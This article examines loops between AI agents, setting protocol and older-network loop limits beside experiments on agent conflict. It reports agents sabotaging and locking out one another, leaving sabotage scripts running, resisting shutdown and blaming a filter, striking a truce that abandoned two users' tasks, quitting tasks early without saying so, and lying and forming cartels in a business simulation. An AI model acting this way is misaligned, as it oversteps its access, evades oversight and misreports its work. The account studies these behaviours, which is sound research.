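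Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard for agents that delegate work to each other, assumes this limited view. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, agents cooperate without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for such standards, the delegating agent gets a task number, the states the task passes through and a card that describes the other agent.

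A failure between two agents is easy to blame on the wrong one. Schifter (2026), in *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, describes an assistant at the data company Eon that passed questions to remote agents. A conversation would work for twenty minutes and then begin to fail because the remote agent's history had outgrown its context window, but the failure looked like a bug in the assistant. Eon could look inside the remote agents it had built, which a company can't do when it calls another owner's agent.

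Eon worked around the error by changing part of the conversation's identifier, so that the remote agent started again with an empty history. That is sensible when the conversation is useful, but in a loop it would remove an error that might have ended the exchange.

Schifter also notes that a caller can't reliably tell from an A2A error whether the failure is temporary. If the caller assumes it is and keeps retrying, its log shows repeated failures by the partner, while the partner's log shows repeated copies of the same request from the caller.

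### Rules from older networks

Email had this problem long before AI agents did. If two people on holiday both have automatic replies turned on, each reply can trigger another. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), the standard also known as RFC 3834, forbids programs from automatically answering every message. Programs should mark their automatic replies with the header line "Auto-Submitted: auto-replied" and shouldn't send automatic replies to messages that carry it.

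The standard also limits repeated replies, which works even when the other side ignores the mark. A program shouldn't send the same absence notice to the same person more than once in several days (seven is recommended). Suppose Ann writes to Ben while both are away, and neither program recognises the mark. Ben's program sends a notice and Ann's program answers it, but Ben's program doesn't reply again because it has already sent Ann a notice that week. Each automatic reply should also go to only one recipient, so that one message doesn't trigger several more replies.

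Companies can't simply copy the rule against answering marked messages, because their agents have to answer each other's automatic messages to do their work. Moore allows programs to request replies from other programs and requires those that do to prevent loops, but doesn't prescribe a method. An earlier draft of the mark, from the internet standards body IETF, included a method, which was a value for messages between applications followed by a loop count, but the final standard left it out.

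The draft had also changed the count from a decreasing number, which the sender was expected to control, to an increasing one, which the recipient would control. The increasing count seems better for companies that don't trust each other, since each can choose the number at which it stops.

Each Internet packet carries a number that limits how many times routers can forward it. The Internet Protocol specification of 1981 calls this number the "time to live" and sets its maximum at 255. The newer version of the protocol calls it the hop limit. Every router subtracts at least one before forwarding the packet and discards the packet when the number reaches zero. If two operators accidentally set their routers to send a packet back and forth, one of the routers will eventually discard it. That router can send an error message to the packet's source, but a further rule forbids error messages about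 error messages.

Content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their users, can detect a loop the first time a request comes back. *Loop Detection in Content Delivery Networks (CDNs)* (Ludin, Nottingham and Sullivan, 2019) explains that when a website uses several of these networks, settings managed by different parties can accidentally send a request round in a circle. This standard, RFC 8586, defines a header called CDN-Loop, to which each network adds its own identifier before forwarding a request. If a request arrives with a network's own identifier already in the header, that network has handled it before.

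An older header, Via, could in theory have done the same job as CDN-Loop, but some servers used it for other purposes. CDN-Loop works only if every network on the path keeps it, so Ludin and colleagues require networks to prevent their customers from changing or removing it. They also warn that anyone can write a false header, so a network shouldn't trust its contents. A network could sign its entry, but the standard doesn't define how.

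### One claim and three companies

An invented example shows how a hop count would work between agents. A courier loses a parcel, and the shop's agent asks the courier's agent for compensation. The courier's agent passes all claims to its insurer's agent, which asks the shop's agent to have the courier confirm the loss. The shop's agent then writes to the courier's agent again. The courier's agent treats this message as a claim and passes it to the insurer's agent.

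If each message takes 30 seconds, a full pass of three messages takes a minute and a half. Without a limit, the agents complete 960 passes a day and send 2,880 messages. Each company receives 960 requests, all from a known partner about a real parcel. At 40 cents a call, each company pays $384 a day.

Now suppose the shop's first message carries a hop count of 8. Each company's program copies the number from the incoming message, subtracts one and sends nothing if the result is zero. The program has to do this because the model writes a new message each time and might leave the number out.

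| Message | From | To | Hop count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shop | Courier | 8 |
| 2 | Courier | Insurer | 7 |
| 3 | Insurer | Shop | 6 |
| 4 | Shop | Courier | 5 |
| 5 | Courier | Insurer | 4 |
| 6 | Insurer | Shop | 3 |
| 7 | Shop | Courier | 2 |
| 8 | Courier | Insurer | 1 |

After message 8, the insurer's program gets zero and passes the claim to an employee. The exchange has lasted four minutes, and no company needed to see the whole loop.

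If the messages had carried a list of names like CDN-Loop's, the shop would have found its own name there at message 3. But a message that returns to an agent isn't always a mistake. If the insurer had asked for a photograph of the parcel's label, the shop's answer might have settled the claim. A rule for agents would therefore have to count a message's visits to each agent and allow a few.

One company can defeat both methods. If the courier's program ignores the incoming number and starts every message at 8, the count goes 8, 7, 6 and then back to 8 for as long as the agents run. If the courier doesn't pass on the list of names, neither the shop nor the insurer ever receives a list with its own name on it.

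The shop can protect itself without anyone's help by counting messages per claim. All three companies need some way to identify the parcel, so the shop's program could recognise messages about the same claim and pass it to an employee after the fifth. This limit follows the same idea as the seven-day limit on absence notices. The count fails only if the shop can't recognise the claim, for instance because the insurer gives it a new number every time.

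### What A2A and MCP provide

The A2A protocol limits individual tasks but not the exchange as a whole. A task can't receive further messages once it has completed, failed, or been cancelled or rejected, but the caller can start a new task in the same conversation. A loop can therefore continue as a series of finished tasks, each of which may count as a success. The specification's two standard request parameters are the protocol version and a list of extensions, and neither is a hop count. A caller can ask the other agent to cancel a task, but the protocol doesn't guarantee that the cancellation will succeed.

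A2A's identifiers may not follow a claim around the loop either. An agent that receives a message without a conversation identifier may create one, so the three companies could end up with three identifiers for one claim. Developers can put a hop count in A2A's free-form metadata or define an extension for it, but a partner that doesn't know the extension won't enforce the limit. Schifter points out that there is no registry where developers can look up what an extension means.

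Version 1.0 of A2A lets an agent pause a task and ask for authorisation, and the request travels back along the chain to someone who can decide, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). The protocol doesn't specify what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. If an employee at the shop allows the agent to contact the courier, the permission might cover one message or a thousand. The agent also has to ask, and nothing about the shop's messages would seem to need permission.

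The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to data and tools, including tools that other companies run and that may call agents of their own. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which covers the version of 28 July 2026, describes how requests can carry trace identifiers. If every company passed these on, engineers could reconstruct a loop afterwards, but the identifiers wouldn't stop it. The same version requires a `ttlMs` field on some responses. Its name resembles the packets' time to live, but it only specifies how long the caller may reuse a stored response.

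The new version of the Model Context Protocol makes it easier for an owner to limit calls to its own tools. According to the release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each web request now names the tool in a header, so a gateway can count calls without reading the rest of the message. But the protocol no longer keeps track of sessions. A server that needs to connect several calls creates an identifier and relies on the caller's model to send it back. A limit tied to that identifier would be ineffective because it would depend on the model's output. Counting calls by the caller's verified account would be safer.

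An MCP feature called sampling lets a tool's server ask the caller's model to write text, over as many rounds as the server needs. The specification from Model Context Protocol (2025) notes only that the server "might cap" the number of rounds, so the cap is optional and left to the side that normally doesn't pay for the model. The July version discourages new use of sampling and suggests that servers call a model provider directly, in which case their owners would pay for their own loops. Existing uses will continue to work for at least a year.

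### Proposals for agents

Some developers have added their own counts. Solace's *Agent-to-Agent Protocol*, the documentation for a commercial system that connects agents, describes a `callDepth` field that records how many levels deep a chain of agents calling agents has gone. Each agent has a limit on this depth. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Delegation* describes a preview extension with a similar limit, `maxDepth`. The extension also prevents an agent from passing on more authority than it received.

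A depth limit would stop the three companies' agents if each kept its task open while it waited for the next agent to reply. It might not stop them if each finished its task with an answer such as "please ask the courier", because the next request could start a new chain at depth zero.

A governance toolkit from Microsoft adds loop detection to A2A and can limit how often each outside agent sends requests. Its example allows 30 requests a minute. In the lost-parcel loop, each company receives two requests every three minutes, which is 1/45 of that limit. Rate limits are more useful against floods, such as the one in Anthropic's queue experiment.

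A proposal about permissions might solve the problem of the missing header. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record of every agent that has passed on a permission, with the restrictions at each step and cryptographic confirmation from the delegating agent. The draft, dated June 2026, is not an adopted standard and concerns authorisation rather than loops. But if the record included a hop count, an agent that removed the record would also lose its permission to act, so companies would have a reason to keep the count intact.

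### Bots on Wikipedia

Bots with different owners have edited Wikipedia for over two decades. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova et al., 2017) examined how often these bots undid each other's edits in 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010. On the English edition, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the ten years, while the average human editor reverted other people 3 times. Some pairs of bots kept reverting each other for years.

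Geiger and Halfaker (2017) repeated the analysis and disagreed with the interpretation. They read the bots' edit summaries, looked at what each edit was for, and concluded that the great majority of the supposed fights were routine maintenance. For example, if an editor renames a page, a bot updates the links that redirect to it. If the editor later changes the name back, another bot undoes the first bot's work by restoring the old links, but both edits were correct at the time.

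That reply is persuasive because it explains the individual edits, not just the totals. It also shows the risk of cutting off a partner's agent based on a count alone. Two agents might change a delivery date back and forth because the customer keeps changing her mind.

Wikipedia's bots were also much slower than language-model agents can be. An average of 105 reverts in ten years is one every five weeks, while two agents exchanging two messages a minute send 105 in under an hour. And Wikipedia has advantages that companies lack. Anyone can see a page's full history, operators normally need approval for their bots, and administrators can block any misbehaving bot, whoever owns it.

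### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, automated traders with different owners contributed to a sudden fall in US markets. The two market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, describe the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. A large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion in total. These contracts track the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price.

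High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less, bought some of these contracts and began trading them among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. For example, a program that aims to sell 9% of the volume will try to sell 900 contracts in a minute when 10,000 are traded. If traders double the volume by reselling the same contracts to each other, it will try to sell 1,800, even though nobody wants to own any more of them.

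The price of E-Mini contracts fell by more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in them for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to recover. The regulators report that selling pressure eased and buyers' interest increased during the pause. A single event with no comparison can't show how much of the recovery the pause caused. But the selling program kept running for several more minutes while prices rose, so its end can't explain the start of the recovery.

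The selling program's mistake is easy to repeat with language-model agents. The program used trading volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. A company might similarly take a large number of messages as a sign that its agents are getting work done.

A five-second pause would work less well between agents than in the market. Many single model calls take longer than that, and the two agents would resume with the same histories and instructions. New buyers could enter the market during the pause, but a pair of agents has no other participants who could change the outcome. A pause between agents would have to last until a person stepped in, as with a circuit breaker inside one system.

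The exchange could also pause trading for everyone, because every E-Mini order passed through it. It couldn't pause trading in shares, which happened elsewhere. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels. Similarly, a platform that hosts two agents could stop the messages they send through it, but not the emails they send each other outside it.

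### Who pays, and who may stop it

By default, each owner pays for its own agent's calls, so a loop can cost one side far more than the other. Suppose each request from the shop's agent costs the shop 2 cents, while the insurer's agent rereads a long file every time, which costs the insurer 40 cents. After 960 passes in a day, the shop has spent $19.20 and the insurer $384. But if the insurer charges the shop 50 cents per request, it takes in $480, makes $96 that day from the loop, and has little reason to look for loops.

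It may not be clear who should pay for the damage. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 survey by Hammond and colleagues, points out that responsibility is harder to assign when several agents cause harm by interacting. In the lost-parcel example, all three agents followed reasonable instructions, and each company could have stopped the loop. After the flash crash, the exchanges and the securities industry's own regulator agreed to cancel the most extreme trades. No such body oversees companies whose agents write to each other directly, so these companies would need to agree in advance on a maximum number of messages per claim and on who pays for any beyond it.

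Anthropic observes that agents enter a market with no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to. Their owners have both, but that helps only if a partner can find out who the owners are and contact them. Under the email standard, an automatic service should send its replies from an address that reaches the person who maintains it, and the same rule would suit agents.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., 2025) proposes controlled markets for agents, with circuit breakers among the safeguards. The market's operator could halt a loop even if neither owner had noticed it, as the Chicago exchange did. The proposal would help only with agents that deal through the market, and someone would have to choose what triggers a halt. Prices wouldn't reveal the lost-parcel loop, but the number of messages per settled claim might.

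Without such an operator, each company can halt only its own part of the loop. The insurer's program could reject the current A2A task, but the shop's agent could then open another, so the program would also have to reject new tasks about the same parcel. It should still accept the shop's other claims. The insurer should also be careful about trusting hop counts from outside, because someone could send a false count of 1 to get a genuine claim stopped. The harm would be much smaller if the program passed the claim to an employee instead of discarding it.

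## Do more capable agents get out of loops by themselves?

More capable agents often end loops that trap weaker ones, but they don't do so reliably and can do a lot of damage first. The most direct evidence is an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, in which copies of one model kept undoing each other's work. Copies of the most capable model nearly always reached an agreement, while copies of two older models usually continued until one locked the others out or time ran out. Tests by other researchers are less encouraging, though few of them involve loops.

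### Three agents and one program

Anthropic gave three copies of a model a separate virtual machine each. A fourth machine ran a Python program, which each agent was told to port to a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). At first, none of the agents knew the others existed. The researchers observed each run for four hours and completed 120 runs per model.

Each instruction was ordinary by itself, but the three were incompatible because only one version could replace the original. If the Rust agent installed its version, the TypeScript agent would find its own version gone and reinstall it. This is the same kind of loop as the one between the two agents that keep changing the dates in a spreadsheet, except that these three agents tried to find out who was responsible.

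At first they usually got the answer wrong. All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, which is a fairly natural conclusion for an agent whose work keeps disappearing and that doesn't know anyone else has a similar job. But an agent that thinks it has an opponent will try to disable that opponent, which gives the other agent real evidence of hostility. Each response therefore tends to be harsher than the last, which makes this a runaway loop.

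The agents shut down each other's programs, disguised their own code and took away each other's access to the shared machine. They also wrote scripts that repeated the sabotage automatically. Like the scripts that Ash left running in *Agents of Chaos*, these could keep running while the model did something else.

### How the conflicts ended

Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all three agreed on a solution. The remaining runs were still unsettled when the four hours ended.

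With Mythos 5, 98% of runs (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Hyrax's *When Agents Fight* (2026) puts the share that ended by force at 61% for Sonnet 4.6 and 60% for Opus 4.6. These two figures deserve some caution because Hyrax may have read them off Anthropic's chart, and it sells software that checks agents' code. Runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours, while dozens of runs with the two older models remained unresolved.

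The difference is too large to be due to chance. Based on 120 runs, the true rate of truces for Mythos 5 in this setting is probably at least 94%. It is less clear how useful a truce is.

In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then reversed this and made a truce. Anthropic says Mythos-class models often did this but gives no count, so we can't tell from the 98% figure how many runs were free of force. Hyrax concludes that more capable models fought just as much, but Anthropic's published results don't establish that.

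Recognising a loop can also lead an agent to use force. One copy of Mythos Preview considered removing the others' access, and weighed the possible harm to real colleagues against an endless conflict that would make the program unusable. A model that is better at spotting loops could therefore be quicker to lock out its partners.

In many of the peaceful settlements, the agents worked out that they had conflicting instructions. They removed the sabotage, left written apologies, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in.

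In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 settled the matter themselves by agreeing to compare the program's performance in each language and let the winner keep control. In one run, the Rust agent noted in its reasoning that Rust would probably win and that it should avoid seeming to choose measures that favoured Rust. The Go and TypeScript agents lost and abandoned the tasks their users had set.

The blog post *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) objects that this deal failed two of the three users. If one agent had won by force, two users would also have gone without the result they asked for. The agents ended their loop, but nobody with authority over the program had chosen its language.

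### What the experiment can't show

All three agents in each run were copies of one model. This may have made agreement easier, because a proposal that looks fair to one copy probably looks fair to the others. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), a test with simple games, some models used the fact that they were playing a copy of themselves, but only when both copies had to make the same choice. When the copies needed to take different roles, they tended to pick the same one. Several of the models with very poor results were small enough to run locally, so Mythos 5 might do better.

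Mixed groups could also be less peaceful than groups of Claude models. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on game theory, and the models reached the best outcome for the group in 61% of cases. Anthropic's models did best on average, ahead of those from Meta, OpenAI, Google and others. So an experiment with only Claude models may give a more favorable result than the same experiment with agents from several companies.

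The researchers also created the conflict by assigning incompatible tasks, and they gave the agents enough control of the shared machine to lock each other out, so the results don't show how often such conflicts arise in normal use. Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the experiment, but doesn't describe the incident.

Agents can also come into conflict when their tasks are compatible. Anthropic reported one such case in its June 2026 documentation for Mythos 5, as quoted by users of the forum Hacker News. Several copies of the model had maths problems to solve, and a fault in the surrounding program sometimes started them in the same folder, with shared files and usage limits. Many of them shut down other agents and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some wrongly concluded that an automatic filter was reacting to words in their reasoning.

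This was the same model that made peace in 98% of the other runs. The outcomes may have differed because the agents moving the Python program could discover each other and negotiate, whereas an agent that blames a filter has nobody to negotiate with. Anthropic observed the maths incident only once, so we can't tell from it how likely the problem is.

Agents can also waste each other's work without any hostility. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that, at one stage of building the compiler, fixed the same bug and overwrote each other's changes.

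Another difficulty is that Anthropic makes the models it tested. It published results that embarrass its products, which makes the account more believable, but it didn't release the code others would need to repeat the experiment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 also reports that the model was somewhat more likely than many recent Claude models to consider that it might be in a test, and a model that suspects a test might behave better. When the company suppressed this suspicion in its main safety tests, behaviour didn't change dramatically, but those tests may not have resembled this experiment.

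The results will also date quickly. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 11 November 2026.

### The case for relying on better models

The argument for better models is that the model usually decides when to stop, as it does in Codex, so a newer model that is better at judging when the work is finished should make loops shorter without anyone rewriting the program. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveys 17 widely used agent frameworks, including others that let the model decide. In Hugging Face's smolagents, for example, the model ends a run by calling a tool for the final answer.

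A good model that understands the conflict can also repair the damage and ask the users which language they want. A limit on calls would have stopped the three agents but left the program in whatever state it was in.

There is some evidence that this is happening. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a game. In the groups of 80, agents using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents using newer models merged most of theirs. Those using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so mainly by staying out of each other's files, and only those using Sonnet 5 had a high merge rate while also sharing much of their work. Staying out of each other's files limits what agents can build together, but it is a sensible way to avoid loops.

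Weak models are also more likely to run until something stops them. In *WorldBench* (2026), which tests agents in many languages, weak models reached the step limit more often and finished cleanly less often than strong ones. The limit accounted for up to 43% of the failures of EuroLLM-9B, a small model, while the strongest models mostly failed by giving wrong answers. The two agents on Discord that ended their relay after about an hour also fit this view, although a software fault might have ended it instead.

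However, the relationship doesn't hold everywhere. In the test with scientific simulation software, when the strongest agents failed, they had usually kept running until they reached the step limit. A model that checks its work more thoroughly can take longer to stop.

### Agents that don't know when they are done

The AI Village is a longer-running example of agents with open-ended goals. AI Digest, a research initiative, has run it for over a year. It now has 27 agents, which use different companies' models and work together for eight hours a day. Christine Kozobarich followed the project as an outside observer and describes it in the Asterisk magazine article *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

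In one episode, the organisers asked the agents how they might use a tool for hiring people to do physical tasks. One proposed a giant artwork visible from a satellite, and another reduced this to a scavenger hunt. The agents kept praising each other's ideas, and within five minutes they had expanded the hunt into a worldwide project with buried time capsules, environmental sensors, a data dashboard and activities across 24 time zones. Each addition made some sense given the previous one, but together they made the project unworkable.

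Kozobarich also describes an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, whose agents were supposed to write a constitution and then use it to recommend policies. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000. The agents wrote that they had to avoid getting bogged down in process, then kept adding to it. This suggests that better models won't necessarily escape loops just because they can recognise them. Similarly, Ash diagnosed Flux's confusion on Discord but took no action.

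Making agents more likely to stop isn't a complete solution either. Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly said it would make progress and then quit 80 minutes early. When one agent said it was finishing for the day, others often did the same. The organisers eventually added an automatic reminder for idle agents. The problem persists in newer models. Anthropic found cases where Mythos 5 stopped a task early and its internal activity pointed to fatigue or a limited token budget, neither of which it mentioned.

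A person's correction may not help if the agents don't believe it. In another episode, the Village's agents invented a document and spent a day searching for it. When people told them it didn't exist, the agents took this as an attempt to deceive them.

The Village isn't a controlled experiment, and Kozobarich presumably chose the more striking episodes, some of which involve models that are now old. She quotes Opus 4.6 as writing that stopping is the hardest skill for an agent and that its architecture rewards activity, but a model's description of its own design is weak evidence about how its developers trained it. She concludes only that more capable models may make better workers but won't automatically make better workplaces.

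### Why individual ability may not be enough

People who doubt that better models will solve the problem can point to tests in which agents that did well alone did worse in groups. Anthropic gave each agent in a group of four different facts about a decision, such as whom to hire. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time. With most models, groups were right only 17–36% of the time, because they tended to rely on the facts every agent already had. Groups of Mythos 5, the best model, were right about 85% of the time, which was still below the single agent's result.

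More reasoning can make coordination worse. In one game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), the agents could take a guaranteed reward of 5 or try for more by signalling with a light, though they hadn't agreed what the signal meant. With unfamiliar partners, they scored well below 5. When smaller models such as GPT-5 mini reasoned for longer, they more often imagined an agreement that didn't exist. Two agents in a loop could similarly each believe the other had promised to stop.

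Models also differ in how they behave after failing, and ability alone doesn't explain the differences. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) tested single agents with large sets of tools. GPT models tended to give up, DeepSeek and Llama models used wrong values, and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching without making progress. Changing the task affected how often each model failed, but mostly not the way it failed. A system that stops promptly with one company's model might therefore keep going with another's, even if both models score equally well on ordinary tests.

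In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), some of the eight models also withheld information that other agents needed, even though sending it had no downside for them and they had been told to maximise the group's success. This could produce a livelock if the other agent keeps asking. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports simulations showing that stronger models can make the group's outcome worse when agents compete for something scarce, as they did in Anthropic's job queue.

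Training may be part of the reason. Suppose, as a simplified example, that an agent earns 1 point for completing a task and nothing otherwise. If another attempt has a 1% chance of success, continuing is worth 0.01 points on average and stopping is worth nothing. The agent therefore learns to continue, however small the chance. If it lost 0.02 points for every attempt, stopping would be better. Developers can include such penalties, and they keep most details of their training secret, so this example shows only that training could reward useless activity.

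In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, worries that more aggressive training will make agents overeager, and that small mistakes in their instructions will then lead to surprising conflicts. He also notes that OpenAI thinks training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more likely to defer to each other in the Hugging Face attack. An agent that readily defers might be easier to negotiate with, but it might also go along with another agent and stay in a loop.

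One of Anderson's examples partly supports the optimists. In a simulated business competition, Claude models lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this to training the models for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents. When it left that training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Developers may be able to correct bad group behaviour if they test for it, but Anderson found very few tests of several agents together in the documentation companies publish with new models.

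Agents that stop a loop sooner can still take more actions in it if they work faster. As an invented example, suppose a person checks on two pairs of agents every 30 minutes. The older pair takes 2 actions a minute and never stops, so it has taken 60 actions by the time of the check. The newer pair takes 20 actions a minute but recognises the loop after 10 minutes and stops by itself. By then it has taken 200 actions, more than three times as many as the older pair.

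### Better judgement or outside limits?

A limit guarantees that a loop ends, but it doesn't settle questions such as which language a program should use. A capable model may find a good solution to such questions, but it won't always. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, which leaves about two runs in 120 without one.

Besides the usual limits, *The Agents Called a Truce* recommends that someone other than the agents check whether each user got what they asked for. This would catch a deal like the one over the Python program, which the agents could make quickly enough to stay under a limit on calls.

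Telling one agent to take charge is probably not enough. In Anthropic's game experiment, naming one agent chief executive made little difference to the results. *The Agents Called a Truce* argues that this agent had no power to cancel work or control budgets. A coordinating program with those powers could have chosen one language before the three agents started.

The maths incident gives another reason to keep limits outside the agents' control. Agents that try to avoid being shut down by other agents might also try to avoid a real safeguard.

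Better models should make limits less disruptive, because a smaller share of runs will reach them. But limits may remain just as necessary, because companies are also using more agents. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 30% of conflicts between older agents never settle, compared with 1% between newer ones. A company that switches to newer agents and goes from 100 conflicts a year to 10,000 would then go from 30 unsettled conflicts to 100.
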